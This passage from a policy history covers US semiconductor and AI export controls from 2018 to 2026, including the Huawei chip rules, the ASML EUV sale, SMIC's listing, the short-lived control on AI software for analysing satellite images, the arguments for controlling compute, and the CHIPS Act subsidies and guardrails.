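The May version still allowed Huawei to buy chips that other foreign companies had designed. For example, it could order phone processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company whose chips TSMC also made. Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020) said the next change was reportedly meant to stop such purchases.

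BIS made that change on August 17 in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). It extended the rule from Huawei's designs to foreign-made chips from any factory with American equipment, "no matter from whose design" they came. These chips needed a license if they would go into anything Huawei made, bought or ordered, or if Huawei was a buyer, intermediary or user in the sale.

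| Rule | Huawei buys a HiSilicon chip made by TSMC | Huawei buys a MediaTek chip made by TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Content rule | No license, because the chip has almost no American parts | No license, for the same reason |
| May 2020 version | License required | No license, because Huawei did not design the chip |
| August 2020 version | License required | License required |

American companies had complained that the May version put them at a disadvantage, because they needed licenses to sell Huawei even simple chips and their foreign competitors did not. The August version treated American and foreign chips alike. One industry association asked BIS to exempt old manufacturing processes, such as 28, 65 and 130 nm, arguing that chips made that way mattered less for security. BIS refused, saying that the government should review every transaction.

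Officials made one exception, for items that could support only telecommunications systems below the 5G level, and would consider license applications for those case by case. Qualcomm later received permission to sell 4G phone chips to Huawei. Officials based the exception on 5G capability rather than usefulness for AI, which shows that 5G concerned them most.

BIS listed another 38 Huawei affiliates in August, bringing the number of listed Huawei companies to 153. More than half of the additions belonged to Huawei's cloud business, which rents out computing power. BIS gave the same reason as for the earlier affiliates, that Huawei might use them to evade the restrictions.

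### The fall of Huawei's phone business

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei after the May rule and stopped shipping to it in mid-September. Huawei had stockpiled chips, but it could not replace TSMC. SMIC's best process at the time was 14 nm. That was two generations behind the 7 nm process TSMC used for many HiSilicon chips, and even further behind TSMC's newest process, 5 nm.

According to the research firm Gartner, HiSilicon's revenue fell by 81 percent, from $8.2 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021. In the second quarter of 2020, Huawei sold 55.8 million smartphones, more than any other company, by the research firm Canalys's count. Another firm, Omdia, estimated that Huawei's shipments fell from about 190 million phones in 2020 to 35 million in 2021. Huawei reported that its revenue from consumer products fell by half over the same period, from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion.

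The chip restrictions explain only part of this. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, which removed millions of phones from its figures. But it sold Honor largely because the restrictions had left the brand without a secure supply of chips. Huawei's phones had also been less attractive outside China since 2019, when the company's addition to the Entity List cut new models off from Google's apps.

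Huawei's sales to telephone companies, which had started the dispute, fell by only 7 percent in 2021. A phone maker needs tens of millions of new processors each year, while network equipment sells in far smaller numbers, so a stockpile of chips for it lasts longer. The rule therefore did the most damage to Huawei's phone business, which had figured little in the arguments about spying. Huawei later began selling high-end phones again, using processors made in China.

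### Pressure on the Netherlands

The content rule had also failed to cover the most important machine in chipmaking. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV lithography machine to a Chinese customer, which the Nikkei Asian Review and others identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* described how American officials tried to stop the sale. The Commerce Department audited the machine's American content, but one person familiar with the audit said the content was below the rule's 25 percent threshold.

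The United States had to persuade the Dutch, because the Wassenaar Arrangement left the decision to them. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019 to discuss the risks. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on July 18, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with ASML's technology.

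ASML's license had expired on June 30, before the company shipped the $150 million machine, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The government declined to discuss individual licenses, so its reasons are not public, but the timing suggests that the American campaign worked. The campaign's effect was limited to the newest machines. ASML could still ship older lithography machines to China, so it expected its sales there to grow in 2020.

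### SMIC and the 10-nanometer line

In September 2020, BIS sent letters telling certain exporters that they needed licenses for some sales to SMIC because of the risk of military use. Hughes Hubbard noted that BIS was already reviewing applications for these licenses with a presumption of denial.

In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cited China's military-civil fusion policy and evidence of dealings between SMIC and military companies, but did not describe that evidence. SMIC denied working for the Chinese military.

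BIS restricted SMIC without trying to shut it down. It applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology, and promised to consider other license applications case by case. SMIC was then producing chips at 14 nm, so the limit was just beyond its abilities. This resembled the old practice of keeping China a few generations behind, but BIS now set the limit at a fixed process node instead of a distance from the best commercial production.

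The word "uniquely" weakened the restriction on SMIC. Many deposition, etching and inspection machines can serve several process nodes, so a supplier could argue that a machine useful at 7 nm was also useful at 14 or 28 nm. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021) pointed out that SMIC could still import American technology for chips above 10 nm and might already own much of what it needed to make more advanced ones. BIS also did not attach the Huawei footnote to SMIC's entry, so the listing did not cover foreign machines with little American content. The Dutch government's decision, rather than the listing, still kept EUV machines from SMIC.

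Licensing was also more lenient than the stated policies suggest. According to documents that a House committee released in October 2021, BIS approved licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and nearly $42 billion for SMIC's between November 2020 and April 2021. Actual sales may have been much lower than these approved amounts.

Officials did not give AI as a reason for any of these restrictions on ZTE, Fujian Jinhua, Huawei or SMIC. Lightwave's *U.S. Commerce Department closes Huawei chip ban escape hatches* reported that Pompeo defended the Huawei rules in August 2020 by citing privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of new networks. BIS had listed several Chinese AI companies in October 2019, including SenseTime and Megvii, but for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Even so, the Huawei rules cut off production of both HiSilicon's phone processors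 and Huawei's own AI chip, the Ascend 910, which TSMC had been making at 7 nm.

### Weaponized interdependence

In the summer of 2019, soon after Huawei's listing, *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offered a theory of how governments gain this kind of power. Farrell and Newman, both political scientists, argued that international networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few hubs handle most of the connections. A government with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use it, can turn other countries' dependence against them. Many people had instead expected global trade to spread economic power widely, since countries that depend on one another would all have something to lose.

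It can do so by collecting information that passes through the hub, which they called the panopticon effect, or by denying others access to the hub, which they called the chokepoint effect. Their main examples came from finance and the internet. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, gave the US Treasury data for tracing terrorist financing. In 2012, it disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

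The theory fits the Huawei case well, but TSMC, though a hub, was in Taiwan, and in 2019 US export law did not cover most of what it made. The United States had to rewrite the foreign direct product rule to gain legal authority, which it could do because TSMC depended on American suppliers. It had no such authority over the ASML machine in question and had to rely on diplomacy. Its dominance of the supply chain gave it influence in both cases, but it could act without an ally's consent only in the case of TSMC.

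A government that uses a choke point also gives other countries a reason to avoid it. Farrell and Newman expected that countries fearing such pressure might withdraw from the networks or try to reshape them. Huawei had already begun to do this by turning to HiSilicon's designs after May 2019, much as China's National University of Defense Technology had developed the Matrix-2000 after losing its supply of Intel chips.

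Export controls do more damage when the target can't easily replace what it loses, which is why the May 2020 rule hurt Huawei more than the 2019 listing. Huawei could replace some American chips with its own designs fairly quickly because HiSilicon had years of experience and TSMC was willing to manufacture them. To replace TSMC, Huawei needed a Chinese factory of similar quality, which would require machines that China could not yet build.

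The rule also gave companies outside China a reason to avoid American suppliers. A foreign manufacturer could stay outside the content rule by limiting the American parts in its product, but to avoid the new rule it would have to remove every essential American machine from its factory, which no maker of advanced chips could do in 2020. Even so, the incentive to develop alternatives was much stronger than before, especially in China. In October 2019 the Chinese government had set up a second Big Fund with 204 billion yuan, nearly 50% more than the first. It had begun planning the fund before Huawei's listing, so American restrictions were at most part of the reason for it. But Chinese chip companies now had more state money, and their customers could no longer count on foreign supply.

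## Why controls on AI software gave way to controls on hardware, 2018 to 2021

While BIS was cutting off Huawei's chips, it was also looking for a way to control AI itself. In 2018 Congress told the government to find new technologies essential to national security but missing from the control list, and AI was an obvious candidate. The search led to only one control on AI software, which covered programs that find objects in satellite images and expired in 2023. Meanwhile, researchers and a commission created by Congress concluded that the United States would do better to control hardware, above all the machines that make chips.

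### The search for emerging technologies

Before the Export Control Reform Act, BIS relied on presidential emergency powers because an older statute had expired in 2001. Section 1758 of the new act requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad.

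BIS can decide how strict each control should be, but the act requires at least a license for exports to any country under a US arms embargo. China has been under one since 1989, so any technology that BIS identified would need a license for export there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the search with a request for public comment, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, published on November 19, 2018. It listed 14 fields, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The entry for AI had 11 parts and covered most of the discipline, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, and software for scheduling and playing games. It also included "AI chipsets" and "AI cloud technologies," and microprocessors had their own entry. BIS was therefore considering software, chips and rented computing power together, without ranking them.

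These fields were only a starting point, and BIS asked the public how to define an emerging technology and which specific items within each field mattered. Companies and universities still feared sweeping controls. The law firm Akin Gump later described years of "speculation, rumor, gossip and chit-chat" about what the Trump administration would do.

BIS never turned the AI entry into a set of controls. MassPoint, another law firm, suggested that this was because the technologies were hard to define or because the administration's policy toward China kept changing. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and defense. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) said that by March 2021 the Commerce Department had not identified a single technology under the act, and called the delay unacceptable. It also blamed a shortage of technical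 staff in the departments responsible.

BIS would have disputed that count, because in October 2020 it had added six items to the control list and described them as emerging technologies under the act. None was AI software, but two concerned chipmaking: software for designing the patterned plates used in EUV lithography, and know-how for finishing the wafers needed for 5 nm chips.

### A control on software for satellite images

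BIS issued its one control on AI software on January 6, 2020, under the classification number 0D521. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model suited to recognizing images. The software had to be specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial images or point clouds, which are sets of measured positions that together describe a surface. It also had to do all of the following:

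1. provide a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects, such as vehicles or houses, to extract positive and negative samples of the object sought;
2. reduce the variation among pixels by normalizing the scale, color and rotation of the positive samples;
3. train the network to detect the object from both kinds of sample;
4. use the trained network to identify objects in geospatial images, by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive samples.

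An analyst looking for mobile missile launchers might mark launchers in a few satellite photographs as positive samples, and trucks and sheds as negative ones. The software adjusts the launcher pictures to the same size, coloring and orientation, then trains the network on the samples. The network can then search thousands of new photographs for launchers parked at any angle. A program that did all of this through typed commands, without a graphical interface, would not meet the first condition and would need no license under this entry.

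Exporters needed a license for every country except Canada, and officials reviewed applications case by case. The only exemption was for the US government's own use.

Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) called this the first control on civilian goods with military uses that explicitly covered a kind of AI software. BIS issued it under a temporary category, created in 2012 for unlisted items that might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, rather than under section 1758. Akin Gump suspected that BIS chose this category because it wanted to act immediately, and section 1758 requires it to ask for public comment first.

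These criteria were detailed, but BIS did not define "geospatial." Akin Gump noted that some readers might limit the word to images from satellites and surveillance aircraft, while others might include data from a car's laser sensors, rooftop security cameras or even a panoramic phone video with location data. BIS also did not explain in the rule what threat had made the control urgent.

A control in the temporary category lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant international body, in this case the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) granted the first extension in January 2021 and the second a year later. The bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the second was necessary because the pandemic had kept Wassenaar's members from formally meeting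 in 2020, and they had too little time in 2021 to discuss the American proposal.

The control evidently lapsed on January 6, 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of items in the temporary category, gives that date for the software's return to unlisted status, in which most buyers can receive it without a license. CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the table from June 2026 shows no later extension. The under secretary in charge of the bureau could have kept the control without Wassenaar's agreement by determining that it served national security or foreign policy. Some lawyers still treat the control as being in force, perhaps because the entry remains in the table, but the table also still lists an epoxy whose expiry date passed in 2016.

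### Copying, definitions and publication

CSET, the Georgetown research center, published two papers on the difficulties of controlling AI software. The first was the January 2019 letter from its director, Jason Matheny, in reply to BIS's request for comments. The second was a policy brief by Carrick Flynn, published a month after the 0D521 rule.

Software is easy to copy and steal. A company that sells an expensive program has a reason to prevent this, but much AI software is free. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) compared general-purpose AI libraries, such as Google's TensorFlow, to a machine shop in which programmers make specialized tools. Companies give these libraries away because outside programmers improve them at no cost, new employees already know them, and some users later buy the company's other products. These companies want as many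 people as possible to have copies, so they would have little interest in enforcing an export control.

The law also has to define what it controls. Matheny thought it impractical to list all the principles, algorithms, models, architectures, weights and datasets that go into AI. He warned that under a vague rule, conscientious researchers would share less than the law allowed, while unscrupulous ones would exploit the ambiguity. In 0D521, BIS avoided much of this problem by describing one kind of program in detail, but a programmer could then escape the control by leaving out one of the features described.

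Export law also left most AI research uncontrolled because it exempted published software and fundamental research. Software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, such as on an open website, although some encryption software remains controlled even then. Fundamental research means scientific and engineering work whose results researchers ordinarily share. BIS said in its 2018 request that it did not want to change these exemptions. As a result, a company might need a license to send unpublished code to one customer in France, but not to post similar code online, where the Chinese military could download it.

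Controls could also disrupt work inside American laboratories, because giving controlled source code to a foreign employee counts as an export. Akin Gump pointed out that under the 0D521 rule, a foreign programmer on a work visa might need a license to receive source code they had written. Canadians were exempt, and the rule on foreign employees did not apply to compiled programs, which people cannot easily read. Both CSET papers noted that more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and predicted that controls on software would drive some of the best researchers to other countries.

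Flynn also worried about relations between AI researchers and the government, which were already poor. Google had withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, after its employees protested. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and many researchers objected, even though the decision was OpenAI's own. Flynn thought researchers would resist a government restriction even more strongly if they saw no sound security reason for it.

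### The encryption cases

The government had already spent years trying to control software exports in the 1990s, and had largely given up. Until 1996 it treated strong encryption programs as munitions, so exporting one required a license from the State Department. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The rules exempted printed matter, so supporters published PGP's source code in books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the program.

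Two academics challenged the rules in court. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley. The court held that his source code was speech and that requiring a license to publish it violated the First Amendment, but it then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In April 2000 another appeals court, ruling on a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

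By then the government had changed the rules. From January 2000, people could post encryption source code online as long as they notified the authorities. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption too, so the old controls were costing American companies sales without keeping the technology from anyone.

These cases are weaker precedents than their reputation suggests, because neither court issued a final ruling that struck down the controls. They also concerned source code, which programmers read and write. Nobody can read model weights that way, so the free speech argument may not apply to weights. But officials who wanted to require licenses for exporting AI source code could expect lawsuits, and PGP had shown that a license requirement does little once copies are in circulation.

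### Equipment first, chips later

CSET's Matheny supported narrow controls on software products that authoritarian governments could use for censorship or mass surveillance. Flynn argued that existing rules covered most such specialized programs. Flynn also argued that the companies selling them had a commercial reason to prevent copying, unlike companies that gave away general-purpose libraries. Palantir, for example, charged many thousands of dollars per user.

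Both papers recommended controlling chipmaking equipment instead. Officials can define a lithography machine, count how many exist and find out where they are. At the time, US companies made 47 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, Japanese companies 30 percent and Dutch companies 17 percent, with small amounts coming from South Korea and Germany. Flynn noted that one company produced only a few dozen of the most advanced lithography machines a year, at $116 million each, and could not keep up with orders. The equipment for a factory typically cost more than $10 billion, according to Matheny, and its size and fragility made it hard to steal or smuggle.

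The papers also argued that existing controls on equipment had not led China to develop its own, and attributed this to the difficulty of the technology. But those controls were lenient, so China's response to them is weak evidence of how it would respond to strict ones. Flynn acknowledged that the government usually licensed machines for making chips a generation or two behind the best. Chinese factories could therefore buy most of what they wanted and had little reason to pay for inferior Chinese machines.

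The advice on AI chips was very different from what the government later did. Matheny wrote that most exported chips would never threaten security or human rights, and that continued sales would give the United States influence it could use later. Both papers also warned of import substitution, citing the TaihuLight supercomputer, which is a poor example.

Flynn objected mainly to imposing a broad ban on chips before strict controls on the equipment used to make them. A ban would create a large market for Chinese chip companies. If they could still buy foreign equipment, they might be able to supply that market, and the revenue would fund the growth of a competitor. If they couldn't, they would struggle to make the chips despite having the customers and the money. Flynn therefore wanted only restrictions on particular buyers and uses until the equipment controls were in place. In October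 2022, BIS instead restricted chips and equipment at the same time.

### Why compute mattered more

The CSET papers explained why the government could control chipmaking. The argument for doing so also depended on how much AI needed the chips, and evidence about this accumulated quickly between 2018 and 2020.

In May 2018 the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Researchers at Epoch AI later calculated that it had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is slower but still a fourfold increase each year.

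In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, showed what this growth could buy. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, which indicates how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When model size and data increased in suitable proportion, the loss *L* fell steadily with training compute *C*:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

According to this formula, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11 percent. The pattern held over many tenfold increases, and small reductions in loss came with large gains in ability, so a developer could plan to improve a model by buying more chips.

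Training GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, took roughly 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and learned from 300 billion pieces of text, with each piece requiring about six operations per weight. Nvidia's A100, which came out the same year, can perform up to 312 trillion such operations per second. At a realistic 40 percent of that speed, one A100 would have needed about 80 years to train GPT-3, and a thousand would have needed about a month. A small laboratory could read the paper describing GPT-3 but could not train the model without access to a great many chips.

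In August 2020, Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, published *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. The paper describes AI systems as using computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. CSET presented these three parts as a framework for national security decisions, since a government could look for a suitable policy for each. Immigration policy matters most for algorithms, because improving them depends largely on skilled people, whereas export controls are better suited to computing power.

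NSCAI reached much the same conclusion in its final report of March 2021. The commission judged that controls on algorithms would "likely be ineffective" because algorithms were widely available and in commercial use, but that controls on certain hardware could slow a rival's progress in military AI. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Matheny was a member.

The commission's main target was lithography. It wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for sales to China of EUV machines and argon fluoride immersion machines, the most advanced kind that use deep ultraviolet light. Chinese factories already had some immersion machines, which could make chips at 16 nm and below, and the commission expected that a ban would also make them harder to repair. Its goal was to stay two generations ahead of China in advanced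 chips, much like the practice the Commerce Department had described to auditors in 2001. But NSCAI's *Technology Protection* recommended using export controls not only to withhold sensitive goods but also to slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries.

The commission was far more cautious about controlling chips. It warned that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips would badly damage American companies. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only that sellers report their sales to China and certify that buyers would not use the chips to violate human rights. It admitted that such rules would not stop a determined adversary. Nineteen months later, BIS required licenses to sell the most powerful AI chips to China.

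Matheny and Buchanan both joined the Biden White House in 2021 to work on technology policy. Their appointments gave CSET's arguments a route into government, but they do not prove that its papers caused the later controls.

### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives the fullest explanation of why compute suits government control. It names four properties. Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a physical object. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in very few companies. The paper appeared after the first controls on AI chips, so it cannot have inspired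 them, but it helps in comparing compute with the alternatives.

| Property | AI chips | Model weights | Training data | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large data centers are hard to hide, though a few smuggled chips are not | Poor: copying a file may leave no visible trace | Poor: collecting public text attracts little notice | Partly: hiring is often visible, but what people know is not |
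| Excludable | Good for shipments, weaker when customers rent chips in another country | Only while the developer keeps the file secret | Poor for public text, better for private or military data | Partly, through visas and rules on foreign staff |
| Quantifiable | Good: number and speed | Size is easy to measure, ability much less so | Amount is easy to measure, quality much less so | Headcount says little about skill |
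| Concentrated supply | Very high, especially in advanced manufacturing and lithography | High for the best secret models, low once developers publish weights | Low | Low: researchers work in many countries |

Chips do best in every row, but the case for controlling weights is stronger than the debates of 2019 and 2020 suggested. Flynn divided AI software into general-purpose libraries, which companies gave away, and trained programs, each of which had "a single, narrow purpose." GPT-3 fit neither description. It was a trained model that could do many tasks, it had cost millions of dollars to produce, and OpenAI kept its weights secret by selling access over the internet. Weights are also easier to define in law, since they are a particular set of numbers in a file. The advice against controlling general-purpose AI software therefore did not settle whether to control weights, and in January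 2025 BIS tried to control those of the most advanced models. Theft remained a problem, because at two bytes per weight GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The government continued to control some software. Chip-design software can be copied like any other program, yet it has remained one of the main instruments of American policy. The three companies that dominate the market sell licenses instead of giving the programs away, and customers continue to depend on the suppliers. Each new manufacturing process has its own design rules, so a pirated copy becomes less useful as factories adopt new processes, and its user cannot ask the supplier for help when a design fails. BIS relied on this dependence in its Huawei rule of May 2020. In August 2022 it used section 1758, which had never led to a control on AI software, to require export licenses for software that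 designs chips with the newest type of transistor.

### Objections to controlling compute

Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a student article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, applied section 1758's three considerations to both hardware and software. She agreed that most controls on AI software would fail, since rivals can download open models and steal or imitate closed ones. But she concluded that chip controls offered only limited benefits and might backfire.

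Her main concern was lost revenue. China bought 31.4 percent of the world's semiconductors, American companies supplied 53.4 percent of those purchases, and such sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. But these figures cover all chips, including those in phones and household appliances, and a control on AI chips affects only part of that trade.

Cremean also doubted that controls would last. Allies might take over the business that American companies gave up, and China would develop its own products. Her evidence included the TaihuLight supercomputer and the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. She also quoted Peter Wennink, then the head of ASML, who predicted in 2021 that a China shut out by export controls would be able to do everything itself in 15 years. ASML had a strong commercial interest in selling to China, but Wennink also knew better than most how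 hard its machines are to build. Tudor Brown, a former SMIC director, expected controls to slow China by two to five years. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends largely on how much AI can change in the meantime.

Sastry and colleagues' four properties indicate whether a government can enforce a control, but they do not resolve these objections. Section 1758 also requires officials to consider how a control would affect American industry, and a control on chips could be easy to enforce and still be a mistake.

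The history of computer exports gives another reason for doubt. In the 1980s, supercomputers were also physical, measurable and made by few companies, yet export limits based on speed failed as ordinary computers caught up and buyers learned to link ordinary computers to each other. Advocates of compute controls can reply that advanced chips have become much harder to make, and that training a large model takes thousands of them with very fast connections. But any fixed limit on speed will become outdated as chips improve.

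Better algorithms also weaken limits on compute. In May 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match a leading image recognition model from 2012. A country with a fixed supply of chips could therefore keep improving its AI. But a country with more chips can use the better algorithms too, so compute controls may preserve its lead even if they cannot keep a rival below a particular level of ability for long.

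Many military uses of AI need little compute. Cremean pointed to the war in Ukraine, where soldiers have combined cheap commercial drones with fairly basic AI. The software BIS tried to control in 2020 also needs little compute. A network that finds vehicles in satellite photographs can be small enough to train on a single workstation with an ordinary graphics card, so limits on data center chips would not affect it.

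## The CHIPS Act, from supply security to AI subsidies, 2020 to 2026

American companies bought their most advanced chips from factories in Taiwan, an island that China claims and has threatened to take by force. Export controls could keep chips from China but did not reduce this dependence. In 2020 members of Congress proposed paying chipmakers to build in the United States, and in August 2022 the CHIPS Act provided $52.7 billion for the industry and a tax credit for new factories. AI was a minor theme in the debate and became a central justification only later, when demand for AI chips rose sharply and most of the money was going to makers of advanced chips.

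### Why Congress acted

Supporters worried most about Taiwan. A 2021 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, found that 92 percent of the world's capacity for making processors below 10 nm was in Taiwan and the rest in South Korea. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could halt Taiwan's production, and no other country could replace it for years. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, said in July 2022 that losing Taiwan's chips would cause a deep and immediate recession and leave the United States unable to make military equipment.

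Supporters also cited the decline in the American share of the world's chipmaking capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that this share fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022. American capacity grew over those years, but capacity in East Asia grew much faster. American companies still earned nearly half of the world's chip revenue because they designed so many of the chips that others made.

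The industry blamed foreign subsidies for the shift. In a 2020 study for the same trade group, Boston Consulting Group estimated that building and running an advanced factory for ten years cost about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and up to 50 percent more than in China. It attributed 40 to 70 percent of the gap to government incentives. Chipmakers who wanted subsidies had an interest in this result, but China did have its Big Fund, and Taiwan and South Korea did offer tax breaks.

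During the pandemic, the public came to share what had been an industry complaint. Carmakers canceled chip orders in the spring of 2020, and when their sales recovered, the factories were already busy making chips for laptops and phones. A Commerce Department survey found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Most of the missing chips, however, were old, simple ones made at 40 nm and above. The shortage gave Congress a reason to hurry, but the law it passed reserved only $2 billion for such chips.

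Members of Congress also argued that the country needed a domestic supply of chips for weapons, as they had for Sematech in the 1980s. Jobs helped win votes. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), who studied the act's effect on employment, called job creation a main selling point and arguably a key reason the act was politically viable. But one of the three economists said in an interview for Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that jobs were probably not the primary reason for the act, and that national security and supply chains mattered more, especially concerns about China and Taiwan. The final law supports this reading, since it limits recipients' business in China but sets no minimum number of jobs.

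In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a 40 percent tax credit for chip factories, arguing that American AI should not depend on a supply line China could cut. But the 2020 bills had already proposed the same credit for other reasons. The act directed the Commerce Department to favor projects that would close gaps in domestic supply "across a diverse range of technology and process nodes" and provide secure chips for the military and critical infrastructure, but it gave AI chips no special priority. AI appears more prominently in a separate part of the law on scientific research, and President Biden mentioned it at the signing alongside quantum computing and biotechnology.

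### From the 2020 bills to the signing

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory on May 15, 2020, after talks with the Trump administration. Less than a month later, Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act. The bill proposed a 40 percent tax credit and $10 billion to match incentives from states and cities. The American Foundries Act, from another bipartisan group, proposed $25 billion, mostly in grants.

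In July 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 4 to add a version of these plans to the annual defense bill. President Trump vetoed the bill over unrelated provisions. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, and the bill became law on January 1, 2021. Section 9902 allowed the Commerce Department to subsidize chip factories but provided no money for the subsidies.

On June 8, 2021, the Senate voted 68 to 32 to provide the money as part of the United States Innovation and Competition Act, a much larger bill on competition with China. The House passed its own version in February 2022 by 222 to 210, almost entirely with Democratic votes. For months afterward, the two chambers could not reconcile their provisions on trade, climate and immigration. At a Senate hearing in March 2022, the chief executives of Intel and Micron asked Congress to hurry, and companies that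 had announced factories threatened to slow construction.

Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in June 2022 that there would be no bill if Democrats pursued a separate climate and tax package without Republican support. Democrats responded by cutting the competition bill down to the parts with the broadest support, chips and science, and adding a 25 percent tax credit. The Senate passed it on July 27 by 64 to 33. Seventeen Republicans voted for it, and Bernie Sanders was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote against it. That evening, Democrats announced a deal on the climate package, and House Republican leaders then urged their members to oppose the chips bill. The House passed it the next day by 243 to 187, with 24 Republicans in favor and one member voting "present." President Biden signed it on August 9.

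### Grants, research money and a tax credit

The full CHIPS and Science Act authorized about $280 billion, but much of that was for research agencies and depended on later budgets. Congress did appropriate the $52.7 billion for chips.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Building, expanding and equipping factories | $39 billion |
| Research and development, including packaging | $11 billion |
| Chips for the Defense Department | $2 billion |
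| Work with allies on supply chains | $0.5 billion |
| Training workers | $0.2 billion |

The Commerce Department could use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion for loans and loan guarantees. It began taking applications in February 2023. A successful applicant signed a preliminary agreement, went through a review of its finances and plans, and then negotiated a final award. The department reimburses companies in stages as they reach agreed milestones. It announced the first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the act became law.

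The tax credit is simpler and may cost more. A company that builds a chip factory, or a factory for chipmaking equipment, subtracts a share of its investment from its taxes. If the credit exceeds the taxes it owes, it can receive the difference in cash. Companies do not compete for the credit, and Congress set no ceiling on the total. Budget officials expected it to cost about $24 billion. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate from 25 to 35 percent, and investment has since grown far beyond the early forecasts. If only half of the $265 billion that TSMC has pledged to invest in the United States qualified at the new rate, the credit would be worth about $46 billion, seven times the company's grant.

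Companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify for the credit.

### Limits on recipients' expansion in China

Congress wanted to keep a subsidy for a company's factory in Arizona from freeing the company's own money for a factory in China, so recipients of CHIPS Act subsidies must accept what the Commerce Department calls guardrails. For ten years after the award, a recipient may not make a significant investment that materially expands its chipmaking capacity in a "country of concern," meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

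The department defined these terms in a final rule in September 2023. The rule classifies processors made at 28 nm or an older node as legacy chips and sets separate limits for memory.

| Factory in a country of concern | What the recipient may do for ten years |
|---|---|
| Makes chips more advanced than the legacy limit | Raise capacity by no more than 5 percent |
| Existing factory for legacy chips | Raise capacity by less than 10 percent |
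| New factory for legacy chips, or a larger expansion of an old one | Build only if at least 85 percent of the output goes into products used in that country |

The department treats certain older chips, such as radiation-resistant chips for military use, as advanced regardless of their node. Recipients also may not conduct joint research with organizations that the US government considers a security concern, or license sensitive technology to them. If a company breaks these terms, the department can take back the entire award. A similar rule applies to the tax credit.

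The department set the memory thresholds to match the export controls of October 2022, at 18 nm for DRAM and 128 layers for the flash memory used in storage. For processors, it chose a stricter limit than the 16 or 14 nm in the export rules. Under the guardrails, an expansion counts only if the company adds clean rooms or other production space, so only export controls can stop a company from replacing old machines with better ones inside an existing building.

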